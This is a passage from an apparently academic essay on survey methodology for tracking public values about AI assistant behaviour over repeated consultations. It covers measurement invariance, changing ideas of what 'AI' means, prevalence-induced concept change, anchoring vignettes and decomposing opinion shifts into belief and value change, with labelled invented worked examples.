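Leitgöb and colleagues define reprioritisation as a change in the respondent's values. They give the example of someone who comes to care less about money as they grow older, so that their wages count for less in how satisfied they are with their job. Reprioritisation interferes with the comparison a quality-of-life researcher wants to make, but in a consultation about values it may be the change the organiser is looking for.

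Suppose a developer measures overall approval of an AI assistant through ratings of its honesty, speed and respect for privacy. If the loading of honesty rises between consultations, the same difference in overall approval now goes with a larger difference in honesty ratings. The scale fails the test for equal loadings, and the developer might follow the usual advice and drop honesty from the comparison. But the loading may have risen because honesty now matters more to people, which would fit the definition of genuine value change if it lasted.

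A loading can also rise because people have learned enough about AI to rate honesty less haphazardly, or because new products differ more in honesty than the old ones did. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* describes a revised theory in which reprioritisation is one way an answer's meaning can change, not the reason for the change. A developer that sees a loading rise should therefore ask people directly how they would trade honesty against speed, preferably by repeating a question from the first round.

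### Is non-invariance an overstated problem?

In *Non-invariance?*, a study of international surveys of values, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that a failed test does not necessarily rule out a comparison. They hold that a main cause of failure is arithmetic, because answers have a fixed top and bottom and countries differ in their averages. They reject methodologists' usual interpretation, which is that people in different countries understand the statements differently.

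The loading of a yes-or-no statement can shrink even if everyone still understands the statement in the same way. The variance of the answers is 0.25, the largest possible, when half of the respondents agree, but less than 0.05 when 95% agree. With so little variation left, the statement's covariance with other statements has to shrink, and its loading is likely to shrink too.

Welzel and colleagues also question the reflective measurement model, which assumes that an underlying value causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. They see a value scale as formative, meaning that the researcher defines it as a combination of parts that need not correlate, much as a cost-of-living index combines rent and food. They would judge a scale by whether it is related to other variables as theory predicts.

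Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. They argued that Welzel and colleagues gave too little theoretical justification for treating values as formative, and that checking a scale against related concepts already assumes the scale is comparable. They also used two examples to show that ignoring non-invariance can substantially distort conclusions. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert maintained their position in *Against the Mainstream* (2023) and offered a mathematical proof that differences in averages produce non-invariance on scales with fixed ends.

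The arithmetic seems right to me, but it matters less for most repeated consultations than for comparisons between countries. A shift from 54% to 60% agreement barely changes the variance of the answers (from 0.248 to 0.240). The effect is larger for statements that nearly everyone supports, such as those that often win in consensus-seeking exercises. If support for one of these grew from 80% to 95%, that real change could make the scale fail the test. Organisers can reduce the problem by including some statements that divide opinion.

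The argument about formative scales is harder to dismiss. If a developer announces in advance that its index is the average response to four particular statements, a rise in the index means that public answers changed, whatever the model implies. In the invented example, though, the rise would still be a poor reason to refuse more requests, because opinion on refusals did not change. Publishing the average for each statement next to the index would prevent that misreading, but it would not settle the dispute over formative scales.

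### Tests on AI scales

Invariance tests of AI scales over time are still rare. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, measured trust in language models among 770 Italian adults, who talked with a chatbot once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Before each conversation, participants rated several statements, including one about trusting language models more than other people. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the comparative fit index (CFI) by 0.010, the usual limit, and the researchers concluded that scores were comparable across the four weeks.

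Hayduk's objection applies here. The starting model had a CFI of 0.891, below the common minimum of 0.90, and an RMSEA of 0.110, above the common maximum of 0.08. The researchers attribute the high RMSEA to the model's complexity. But they used a single trust scale where the original validation study had found two factors, which may be another reason for the poor fit. The sample for this test also included 69 people who had never heard of this kind of AI model before the study. The researchers had left them out of an earlier check because they could not already have an attitude to a technology they didn't know about. By the second week these people had talked to one of the AI models, so the meaning of their answers may well have changed.

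*Within-person reciprocal processes between AI feedback literacy and agentic engagement* used three rounds of data to test a scale of how well people make use of feedback from AI. Requiring equal intercepts across rounds lowered CFI by 0.017, which is too much by the usual standard. When the researchers let two intercepts vary, CFI fell by only 0.003, and they compared averages on the basis of this partial invariance.

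Trust is an attitude and feedback literacy is closer to a skill. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a scale of values about how AI should behave still measures the same thing over time. Existing surveys often lack the data for one. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) looked for nine AI-related concepts in four Pew surveys from 2021 to 2024. Two concepts appeared in three of the surveys and the other seven in two, which was too few surveys for the model of change the researchers had in mind. To run these tests later, an organiser has to repeat the same three or four statements per value in every round, starting with the first.

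### Single questions and common shifts

A single question cannot be tested this way. If its average rises, either the intercept or the value may have risen, and organisers have no other statement to compare it with to tell which. The invented question about refusing widely condemned requests has this problem, and so does any consultation that asks one question per rule. Adding three related statements would lengthen the questionnaire, so organisers may want to do it only for the few values that important rules depend on.

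Even with a long scale, researchers cannot detect a shift that affects every statement in proportion to its loading. If people became warier in general because their idea of what AI is had changed, the averages could look exactly like those in the last column of the first table. The scale would pass every test, and the model's estimate of the underlying value would rise.

Reversed statements help to detect a growing tendency to agree with everything. Suppose a scale consists of statements favouring restraint, and the developer adds one saying that an AI assistant should help with any legal request, however distasteful. People who want more restraint than before would agree less with the new statement and more with the others, while people who have only become more inclined to agree would agree more with all of them. The reversed statement is less useful if people only want to appear more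 responsible, because they will probably reject it and endorse the others, just as they would if their values had changed.

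## When the technology named in the question changes

An organiser can ask "Should AI be allowed to give medical advice?" in the same words for years while people's idea of AI changes. Someone may picture a film robot in the first round, a chatbot in the second, and in the third an agent that can book appointments and spend money through their accounts. If they have always wanted a human to approve risky actions, they might say yes when picturing the chatbot and no when picturing the agent, even though that value hasn't changed.

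The effect on total support depends on how many people have each picture of the technology in mind. In the invented example below, support among people with the same picture never changes.

| What people picture | Would allow medical advice | Share of people, round one | Share of people, round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film robot | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Chatbot | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Agent | 30% | 0% | 40% |

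Total support falls from 48% to 44%. The whole fall belongs to R, the referent term in the sum for an observed shift.

### What moved in the long series

The polling company Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022. According to Ipsos (2026), attitudes changed suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 waves, when ChatGPT appeared, and have changed little since. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the set of participating countries has changed, so some movement in the international averages may come from that.

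A series from a single country avoids this problem. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had reached 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three surveys since.

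One would expect a jump like this if millions of people went from having a vague idea of AI to picturing a chatbot at about the same time. But new beliefs about the dangers of AI or new values could produce the same jump.

The plateau after 2023 is just as ambiguous, because AI products kept changing. People may still be picturing the chatbots of 2023, or they may have become more relaxed about chatbots and warier of agents by the same amount. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* makes the second explanation plausible. In that survey, 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but people were far less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them than with AI they use themselves.

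The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey covers Americans' views on the moral standing of AI, especially AI that might have feelings. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, made 93 comparisons between its first two rounds, in 2021 and 2023, and found nine significant changes. In 2023, people attributed more of a mind to AI, felt more threatened by it, came across more stories about it and thought sentient AI more likely within 100 years. They also expressed more moral concern for animal-like companion robots, the only one of these five changes that sounds like a change in values. AI itself changed between the two rounds, so people who saw more analytical ability in it may simply have been describing the newer systems.

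*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) adds a third wave from late 2024. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The eight-point rise is probably too large to be sampling error, but either four-point step could be, and the researchers advise caution about the trends. What respondents thought the ban covered may have changed too. In 2024, 17% of them believed that sentient AI already existed, so for them the question was about machines already in use.

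### What people have in mind

Surveys rarely ask people what they picture when they read "AI". DSIT's British tracker came close by asking respondents for one word that best represented their feelings about it. "Robot" was the second most common answer in mid-2022 but the fifth in August 2023. "Scary" came first both times, and its lead grew from under 100 mentions to over 180. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on society rose from 20% to 25% over the same period. These changes fit a shift in what people picture, from robots to chatbots, but the question was about feelings, and someone who answers "scary" could be thinking of either.

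AIMS gives respondents a definition of "robots/AIs" and names few particular systems, so that the wording will last. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) acknowledges that people's interpretation of the terms may shift anyway. It also reports that people attributed less of a mind to large language models than to AIs in general. If more people now think of a language model when they read "AI", that alone should lower the mind ratings for AIs in general. Those ratings rose, so a change in what people take "AI" to mean may have hidden part of the increase.

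People may also use a technology without applying the survey's name to it. In the AIMS survey of late 2024, 29% reported having a conversation with a robot or AI, while in the Rutgers survey of November 2024, half of adults reported using a major AI tool. The samples and questions differ, but some people who use chatbots may not have counted them as "robots/AIs".

An experiment in the British tracker suggests that support for AI depends heavily on what it is used for. DSIT showed people five pairs of scenarios, which varied in the AI's purpose, benefits and risks, and asked which they preferred in each pair. The purpose accounted for 61 to 64% of people's choices, compared with 24% for the risks and 13 to 15% for the benefits. Detecting cancer from an X-ray made a scenario more popular, while marking homework or judging whether someone would repay a loan made it less popular. The figure for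 purpose depends on which purposes the researchers chose, and it would have been smaller if they had chosen similar ones. Still, if the public starts to associate AI with loans instead of X-rays, support for "AI" could fall a long way.

### A new object, a new threshold or a new judgement

Suppose more people in the second round say that AI assistants give harmful advice. The assistants may have changed. People may now apply the word "harmful" to milder replies. Or they may object more strongly than before to the same reply, which is the best evidence of the three for a change in values.

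*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) shows how a threshold can move. In the first of its seven studies, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and decided whether each was blue. After the first 200 dots, the researchers began to reduce the share of dots in the blue half of the range for some of the students, taking it from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students, who saw the same mix throughout, did not change their judgements.

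The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent or offered $10 to the most consistent students. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the borderline dots blue. In the last study, which used moral judgements, participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to approve each of 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

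The concept can also narrow. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment and told people in one condition whether each answer was right. These people called fewer dots blue as blue dots became rarer, while people without feedback called more dots blue. Consultations have no correct answers to give as feedback, so widening seems more likely. However, these experiments changed the mix within one sitting, and the effect may not build up the same way over the years between rounds.

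Complaints about harmful advice could stay constant even as AI assistants improve, if people apply the word "harmful" to milder and milder replies. An organiser can check for this by showing the same set of old replies in every round. If people call more of those replies harmful than before, their threshold or their judgement must have changed, since the replies are the same.

Thresholds and judgements are hard to separate completely. Participants on the ethics board changed their decisions about what to allow, not just their use of a word. A stricter standard that the public adopted and kept would count as real value change. To check whether the examples themselves have a temporary effect, an organiser can show a random half of the second round's respondents the first round's mix of replies and the other half a newer, milder mix. If the two halves give different judgements of the replies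 that appear in both mixes, the threshold depends partly on what else people have just seen.

### Describing the system

The simplest way to limit changes in what "AI" refers to is to define it in the question. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) defines AI as enabling computers to do tasks humans typically do, "such as creating text, images, and making decisions". The poll used the same definition in April 2025 and March 2026. This definition excludes some film robots but covers both chatbots and agents. A question about medical advice would also have to state what the system can do without a doctor's approval.

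A fixed scenario is more precise because it describes one system in one situation. An organiser could write a set of them as follows:

1. Describe the capability, for example a program that recommends a dose of medicine but cannot order it.
2. Describe the stakes, for example that a wrong dose could put the patient in hospital.
3. Say what happens without the program, for example that the patient waits three days for a doctor.
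4. Write further scenarios that change one of these features at a time.
5. Repeat every scenario word for word in the next round.

The third step matters because people compare a program with the alternatives. They might accept a mediocre program when the alternative is no advice, and reject the same program once better ones exist.

If answers to the general question change but answers to the scenarios do not, people are probably thinking of a different technology. If the scenario answers change too, people are judging the same technology differently, although they may only have changed their beliefs about how well it works.

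Organisers can also use web probing to find out what people had in mind when they answered the general question. They can collect open-ended replies in a pilot, group them into categories, and use those categories for a multiple-choice version in every round. An analyst can then recalculate the second round's result as if people had the same things in mind, in the same proportions, as in the first round. In the invented example about medical advice, this raises second-round support from 44% to 48%, the same as in the first round.

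The recalculation can mislead because people are not randomly assigned a technology to picture. If the keenest chatbot users are the first to start picturing agents, support among the people who still picture chatbots will fall even though nobody has changed their mind about chatbots. Fixed scenarios avoid this because everyone reads the same description or the organiser randomly assigns the descriptions.

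### Anchoring vignettes

People can agree about what a system does and still use the answer scale differently. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed anchoring vignettes to correct for this. Respondents use the same scale to rate themselves and several hypothetical people described in short texts. King and colleagues explain that because every respondent rates the same hypothetical people, differences in these ratings show differences in how respondents use the scale.

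For an AI consultation, the texts would describe assistants. Suppose respondents say how cautious an assistant should be with legal but suspicious requests, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They also rate the caution of two described assistants. One gives a written warning and then a full written answer, and the other refuses. The organiser replaces each person's preferred level of caution with its position relative to their two ratings:

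- 1: less cautious than the assistant that warns
- 2: the same as the assistant that warns
- 3: between the two assistants
- 4: the same as the assistant that refuses
- 5: more cautious than the assistant that refuses

The table gives invented answers from a typical respondent.

| Answer | Round one | Round two, new use of the scale | Round two, new preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution of the assistant that warns | 2 | 3 | 2 |
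| Caution of the assistant that refuses | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Caution the respondent wants | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Position after correction | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The raw answer rises from 3 to 4 in both versions of round two. In the first version, the respondent rates everything one point higher and still wants an assistant between the two described. In the second, the respondent wants one as cautious as the assistant that refuses. The two descriptions should be far enough apart that few people give them the same rating or put them in the wrong order, because either response makes the respondent's position relative to them ambiguous.

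The method assumes response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that each person uses the scale the same way when rating the described assistants as when stating their own preference. It fails if people judge a researcher's imaginary assistants more leniently than the one they would want to use. Vignette equivalence means that everyone, in every round, understands a given description as the same level of caution, apart from random error.

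Changes in AI threaten vignette equivalence in particular. If the description said only that an assistant "warns the user and then helps", readers in the first round might imagine a written answer and readers in the second an agent that carries out the request. The correction would then treat a change in what readers imagined as a change in how they used the scale. Describing the behaviour in detail reduces the risk. With more than two vignettes, an organiser can also check whether the ratings of one have moved differently from the rest, which suggests that readers now understand that vignette differently.

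### Replacing scenarios that go out of date

Critics can object that fixed scenarios become obsolete just as fixed wording does. If a scenario is outdated, respondents may not take the question seriously, or may answer about a newer system.

An old scenario can still be useful for measuring change, however, because its description stays the same. The first round can also include systems more capable than any on the market. If the organiser in the medical example had asked about an agent in round one, it would have had a baseline by the time agents became common.

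Some scenarios will still need replacing. The organiser can run the old and new scenarios together for at least one round before retiring the old one, as in a bridge between two wordings. The percentages below are invented and show the share of participants who would allow each system.

| Scenario | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers typed questions about symptoms | 62% | 64% | Retired |
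| Recommends a change of dose | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Orders a repeat prescription | 28% | 29% | 32% |
| Chooses and pays for a treatment | Not yet included | 22% | 24% |

The organiser should compare only the scenarios that two neighbouring rounds share, rather than average all the scenarios in each round. The overall average falls from 43% in round one to 33% in round three, although support rose for every scenario, because the organiser dropped a popular scenario and added an unpopular one. Support for the three scenarios shared by rounds one and two rose by an average of two points, as did support for the three shared by rounds two and three, for a total rise of four points. Statistical offices link price indices in a similar way when shops stop selling old products.

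The total has the same weaknesses as a trend linked across two wordings, but the organiser can check it by keeping a few scenarios for longer. Here, results for the two scenarios that ran in all three rounds each rose by four points, which matches the linked total. But after many replacements the series may contain none of its original scenarios, so the organiser should also publish results for each scenario.

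The organiser should set a rule in advance for retiring scenarios, because otherwise a developer could retire those whose results it dislikes. For example, the rule could be to retire a scenario when a third of respondents say they cannot imagine anyone using the system.

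## Separating new factual beliefs from new values

Someone who wanted AI assistants to refuse certain legal requests may change their mind after learning that the refusals mostly turn away harmless users, even though they care about harm as much as before. An organiser who asks only whether people support the refusals cannot distinguish this person from someone who has come to care less about harm.

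### What support depends on

Take the invented statement that an AI assistant should refuse a legal request that most people find morally wrong. Suppose a person thinks that helping with such a request harms someone with probability p. They mind that harm by an amount h, and they mind a needless refusal by an amount c. If they care only about outcomes, they favour refusal when

p × h > (1 − p) × c

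or, after rearranging, when p is greater than c/(c + h). The probability is a belief, while h and c express values. A person who minds harm three times as much as a needless refusal favours refusing if p is above 25%.

If new evidence lowers this person's estimate of p from 30% to 20%, they turn against refusal even though their values haven't changed. They would also turn against it if they still put p at 30% but now considered harm only twice as bad as a needless refusal, because the threshold would rise to 33%.

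### Kitagawa's decomposition

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for breaking down the difference between two rates. Demographers can use it to work out how much of the gap between two countries' death rates comes from one country having an older population. If each consultation round includes a question about factual beliefs, an organiser can use it to work out how much of the change in answers between rounds comes from a change in those beliefs.

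Suppose respondents also say whether AI assistants often cause harm when they help with such requests. Let w be the share who think so, a the support for refusal among them, and b the support among everyone else. Total support is wa + (1 − w)b. The change in wa between two rounds is exactly

w2a2 − w1a1 = (w2 − w1) × average a + average w × (a2 − a1)

where each average is taken over the two rounds. Splitting the change in (1 − w)b the same way and adding the results gives two parts:

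belief part = (w2 − w1) × (average a − average b)

within-group part = average w × (a2 − a1) + (1 − average w) × (b2 − b1)

The table applies this to the rise from 54% to 60%, with three invented versions of the second round.

| | Round one | Round two, only beliefs changed | Round two, both changed | Round two, support within groups fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think AI often causes harm in such cases | 40% | 57% | 50% | 60% |
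| Support for refusal among them | 75% | 75% | 77.5% | 74% |
| Support for refusal among the rest | 40% | 40% | 42.5% | 39% |
| Total support | 54% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Belief part | – | 6 points | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| Within-group part | – | 0 points | 2.5 points | −1 point |

Only the within-group part could reflect value change, and it is harder to estimate than the belief part. In the version where only beliefs changed, with 1,000 people per round, the margin of error is about 1.7 points for the belief part and 4.1 points for the within-group part. So even when a change in belief seems to explain the whole shift, a change in values could have raised or lowered support by several points.

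Organisers who measure many beliefs can use a regression version of the method, which the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder developed separately in 1973.

### Why the arithmetic does not prove a cause

The same percentages can arise when the belief has no effect. Suppose the organiser interviews the same 1,000 people twice. In round one, 600 do not think AI often causes harm in such cases, and 240 of the 600 support refusal. By round two, 170 of the 600 have come to think it does. But 128 of those 170 supported refusal in both rounds, and their new belief only gave them another reason to do so.

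That leaves 430 people who never adopted the belief. Of these, 112 supported refusal in round one and 172 in round two, so all 60 new supporters are people whose belief did not change. Yet total support rises from 54% to 60%, and support within the two belief groups stays at 75% and 40%, exactly as in the version where only beliefs changed.

Re-interviewing the same people would expose this case, which separate samples would miss. Even then, other explanations would remain possible. A single news story might convince people that AI causes harm and also make them angrier about it, so that belief and support rise together without one causing the other.

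### Perceived ability and acceptance

People's beliefs about AI and their preferences for its use go together, though most of the evidence comes from one point in time. In the Public Record, 75% of people thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, and 44% thought the same of service and support. People were more willing to involve AI in the work tasks they thought it did better, but Anthropic compared tasks in a single round, so this does not show that people would want more AI if they learned that it had improved. Some people may also rate AI poorly at a task because they do not want it used for that task.

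Many people also don't want AI involved in their work even when they think it is capable. Nearly half wanted no AI involvement even in research and data analysis, where they rated it most capable. People who use AI every day both at work and at home worried less about every harm on the list, but 74% of them wanted government involvement in AI, compared with 71% of the public. They may want oversight for reasons other than the harm they expect.

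Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, looked for considerations beyond perceived risk and benefit. They had 589 Americans each judge 12 uses or treatments of AI from a list of 100, such as letting AI decide criminal sentences. Participants ticked which of five qualities applied to each item, then rated how acceptable it was. Perceived risk and benefit accounted for 69.6% of the variation in average acceptability. Adding dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability raised this to 91.4%.

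These figures describe differences between items on the list, so they do not show why opinion changes over time. They do suggest that an organiser who asks only about risks and benefits will miss other influences on opinion. If people learned how a system worked and came to see its use as more dishonest, the effect would appear in the within-group part, and the organiser might mistake it for a change in values.

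### Experiments that change what people believe

Randomly assigning information gives better evidence of cause. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in late 2024 with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read fictitious political statements about automation and AI, except for a control group that read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. An optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 percentage points, and a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7.

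But the statements contained policy promises as well as descriptions of effects, so people may have responded to the promises. All the statements, including the optimistic one, also slightly raised support for redistribution, which is hard to explain by new beliefs about whether AI will destroy jobs.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found a similar pattern in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Among 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI's effect on the environment made people more optimistic, lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies.

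New information sometimes worries people without changing which policies they support. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 Americans that AI might cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for retraining, universal basic income or limits on automation. Participants may have doubted that these policies would help, or judged them on other grounds.

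An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information on automation and jobs. The information reduced their concerns, but it shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs.

Golin and Rauh's study helps check whether information changes people's preferences by changing their beliefs. They told workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, and this changed the taxes and handouts the workers preferred. Most of the effect came from workers who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. If the information had worked only by reminding people of unemployment, those who already knew their risk should have reacted too.

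People with settled views may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that several short readings did not significantly change AI experts' agreement with statements about AI as a priority. Experts who wanted to build more powerful AI as fast as possible also held quite different technical beliefs from those who never wanted to build artificial general intelligence.

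Most of these experiments measured support for public policies, and an organiser interested in rules for AI assistants would need to run its own.

### Using an experiment to explain a shift

An organiser can combine such an experiment with the decomposition. Suppose it gives a random half of the second round's respondents true information about harm from AI assistants, and this raises the share who think AI often causes harm by 20 points and support for refusal by 7. The estimated effect of the belief is then 7/20, or 35 more supporters of refusal for every 100 people who adopt it. The belief spread by 17 points between rounds, so it accounts for 17 × 0.35, or about six points, of the shift.

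If support had risen by only two points, the estimated effect would be 10 supporters per 100, and the belief would account for 1.7 points. The 35-point gap between the two belief groups would then be mostly due to other differences between them.

The estimate is valid only if the information affects support solely through this belief, and if the people it persuades resemble those who changed their minds between rounds. With 500 people in each half, the estimate is also imprecise, and the interval for the six points runs from about 1 to 11. The organiser should give the information after the main questions and then ask about support again, so that the information does not affect the answers used to measure the trend.

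### Asking about beliefs in every round

This works only if the organiser has asked about the same beliefs from the start. Beliefs about AI could still change a lot. In the control group of Battiston and colleagues' experiment, only 24% of people knew that language models work by prediction.

A good belief question is about the outcome relevant to the rule, such as how many of 100 requests of a certain kind would lead to someone losing money or getting hurt. A question about general optimism towards AI is a poor substitute. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered for June 2026, measures expectations about jobs and incomes separately from views on regulation and redistribution.

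Unreliable answers to belief questions make value change look larger than it is. Suppose that in the version where only beliefs changed, each person has a 10% chance of giving the opposite of their true belief. The share who report the belief then rises from 42% to 55.6%, and the gap in support between the groups shrinks to about 28 points. The belief part falls from 6 points to 3.8, so the organiser finds 2.2 points of within-group change although nobody's values have changed. Asking several questions about the same belief reduces this error.

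### Conditional questions

An organiser can try to hold a belief fixed, rather than measure it, by asking people to suppose, for example, that an AI system is right 99% of the time. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey of this kind by Simon Friis and James Riley. They asked 2,357 Americans to rate occupations from a list of 940, first with AI as it was and then supposing that AI outperformed humans at a lower cost. The share of occupations with support for automation rose from 30% to 58%. Support did not change for some occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

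Much of the opposition to automation therefore seems to depend on beliefs about performance, and could fade between rounds as AI improves, without any change in values. The size of the effect is less certain, because the question changed performance and cost together, and people who rate an occupation twice may feel they should change their answer.

For a repeated consultation, the organiser can put the original question beside two conditional ones. The figures below are invented.

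| Question about refusal | Round one | Round two, new beliefs | Round two, new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally worded | 54% | 60% | 60% |
| Suppose 1 in 100 such requests leads to serious harm | 35% | 35% | 42% |
| Suppose 50 in 100 such requests lead to serious harm | 80% | 80% | 85% |

If only the answers to the original question change, people have probably changed their estimate of the harm. If the answers to the conditional questions change too, a change in values is a better explanation, provided the questions also specify which system people should imagine.

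People fill in the details that a supposition leaves out. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI specialists to imagine believing that their company's AI model had subjective experience. Of those told that no safeguards protected the model from painful experiences, 56% opposed the project, compared with 18% of those told that safeguards existed and 20% of those told nothing about safeguards. Most people in the last group therefore seem to have answered much as if safeguards existed. If that assumption changed by the next round, their answers would change too.

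Respondents may also refuse to accept a supposition. Someone who distrusts AI companies may read "right 99% of the time" and assume 90% instead. Asking respondents afterwards how believable they found the figure would help identify such people.

### Choices between competing goods

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features. Researchers assume that people choose the option with the highest utility, apart from random influences, and estimate how much each feature contributes to that utility. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses this method to estimate how users weigh ethical principles for AI against one another.

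Such weights are close to the h and c of the simple model. If preventing one harmful answer has a weight of 0.6 and avoiding one needless refusal has a weight of 0.2, people will on average accept three needless refusals to prevent one harmful answer. If they will accept only two in the next round, given the same facts, that is fairly direct evidence of new values. The organiser should compare the ratio rather than the separate weights, because more careless choices by respondents shrink all the weights together.

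*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) shows how telling people the facts can test what they care about. The researchers asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices between AI hiring systems. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and the researchers varied its other features independently.

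| Feature of the hiring system | Change in the chance that people choose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections of 10% instead of 30% | +28.5 points |
| A human decides, with AI involved | +27.2 points |
| A human reviews rejections on request | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 points |
| An independent audit checks for bias | +6.8 points |

The value people placed on a human review hardly changed when the system made more mistakes, staying within three points. If they wanted a review only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when there were more to correct. They may therefore value being able to challenge a decision for its own sake, in which case more accurate AI would not reduce the demand for it.

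However, Wang and colleagues point out that applicants might doubt whether reviews work well in a system with many errors, or might take the offer of a review as a sign that the true error rate was lower than stated. They also warn against reading the effects in the table as rates of exchange, because the effects are averages that mix how many people want a feature with how strongly they want it. Calculating a rate of exchange requires a model of utility.

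### Where facts and values are hard to separate

The simple model treats beliefs as independent of values, but moral views can shape what people believe. In experiments published in 2013, Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto found that reading purely moral arguments about capital punishment changed people's beliefs about its benefits and drawbacks. Similarly, someone who comes to find AI companions degrading may start to believe that these companions make people lonelier. The decomposition would attribute the resulting shift to beliefs, although it began with a new value.

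Eriksson and colleagues found signs that people's approval of an AI use influences their beliefs about its effects. People who accepted a use and people who rejected it largely agreed on which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69), but hardly agreed on which were beneficial (0.20). When the researchers averaged the perceptions of both sides to remove the influence of approval, the five qualities still predicted acceptability, but the variation they explained fell from 91.4% to 46.6%. Organisers can limit the problem by asking about checkable outcomes and paying for correct answers where these exist.

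Another objection concerns what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Calling someone cruel, for example, both describes their behaviour and condemns it. Hilary Putnam argued that nobody can divide such a word into a neutral description and a separate judgement, while R. M. Hare thought it was possible. The objection applies to the belief question in the worked example, because people who start to use the word "harm" more broadly would say yes more often without learning any new facts.

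For many purposes, an organiser can avoid the dispute by asking about injuries, lost money or false statements. But two people may agree on exactly what a flattering chatbot wrote and still disagree about whether it was dishonest, and there may be no neutral question that captures their disagreement.

Some moral views also leave no role for p. A person may think that a machine should never decide whether someone dies, however few mistakes it makes. The model can represent this with an added weight, d, on the side of refusal:

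p × h + d > (1 − p) × c

When d is large enough, no estimate of the harm changes the answer. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measures this kind of opposition to autonomous weapons with three statements, including that using them is morally unacceptable. The researchers intended the scale to capture moral principle rather than expectations about matters such as civilian protection. Someone who agrees with the statements may still care about outcomes, so an organiser could also ask whether they would object if the weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would.

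Even an objection based on principle can depend on a factual belief. Someone may object to AI therapists because they think that a patient deserves to be understood and that a machine cannot understand anyone. If they came to believe that a machine could understand people, they might drop the objection without giving up the principle. A conditional question about the therapist's success rate would not reveal that the objection depends on this belief.

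### Acting on a change of belief

A shift in opinion caused by new factual beliefs may still be a good reason to revise a norm. If people want refusals because they value preventing harm, and good evidence shows that the refusals prevent very little harm, keeping the rule would serve that value poorly. Many lasting moral changes may have begun with new facts or arguments, so an organiser should not discount a shift merely because people learned something.

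A developer should still correct false beliefs before changing a rule, but it has an interest in the answer and could dismiss unwelcome opinions as misinformation. An outside body could check the facts, and the developer could record which belief a revision rests on, so that others can call for a review if that belief turns out to be wrong.

A developer could also ask the public for the threshold and take the facts from elsewhere. If most people would accept three needless refusals to prevent one harmful answer, the assistant should refuse when the chance of harm exceeds 25%. The developer could estimate that chance from incident records and independent tests, and the assistant's behaviour could change with the evidence while the threshold stayed the same. The developer would need a new round mainly to find out whether the threshold had moved. This approach would suit rules about measurable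 harm, but it would leave out people who object on principle, so the developer would have to record and weigh their views separately.

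## Changes in what people are willing to say

People sometimes give an answer they do not believe because the honest one would embarrass them or get them into trouble. If the honest answer becomes more respectable between two rounds, more people will give it, and the percentages will move even though nobody's values have changed. This effect belongs to M, the measurement term in the sum for an observed shift.

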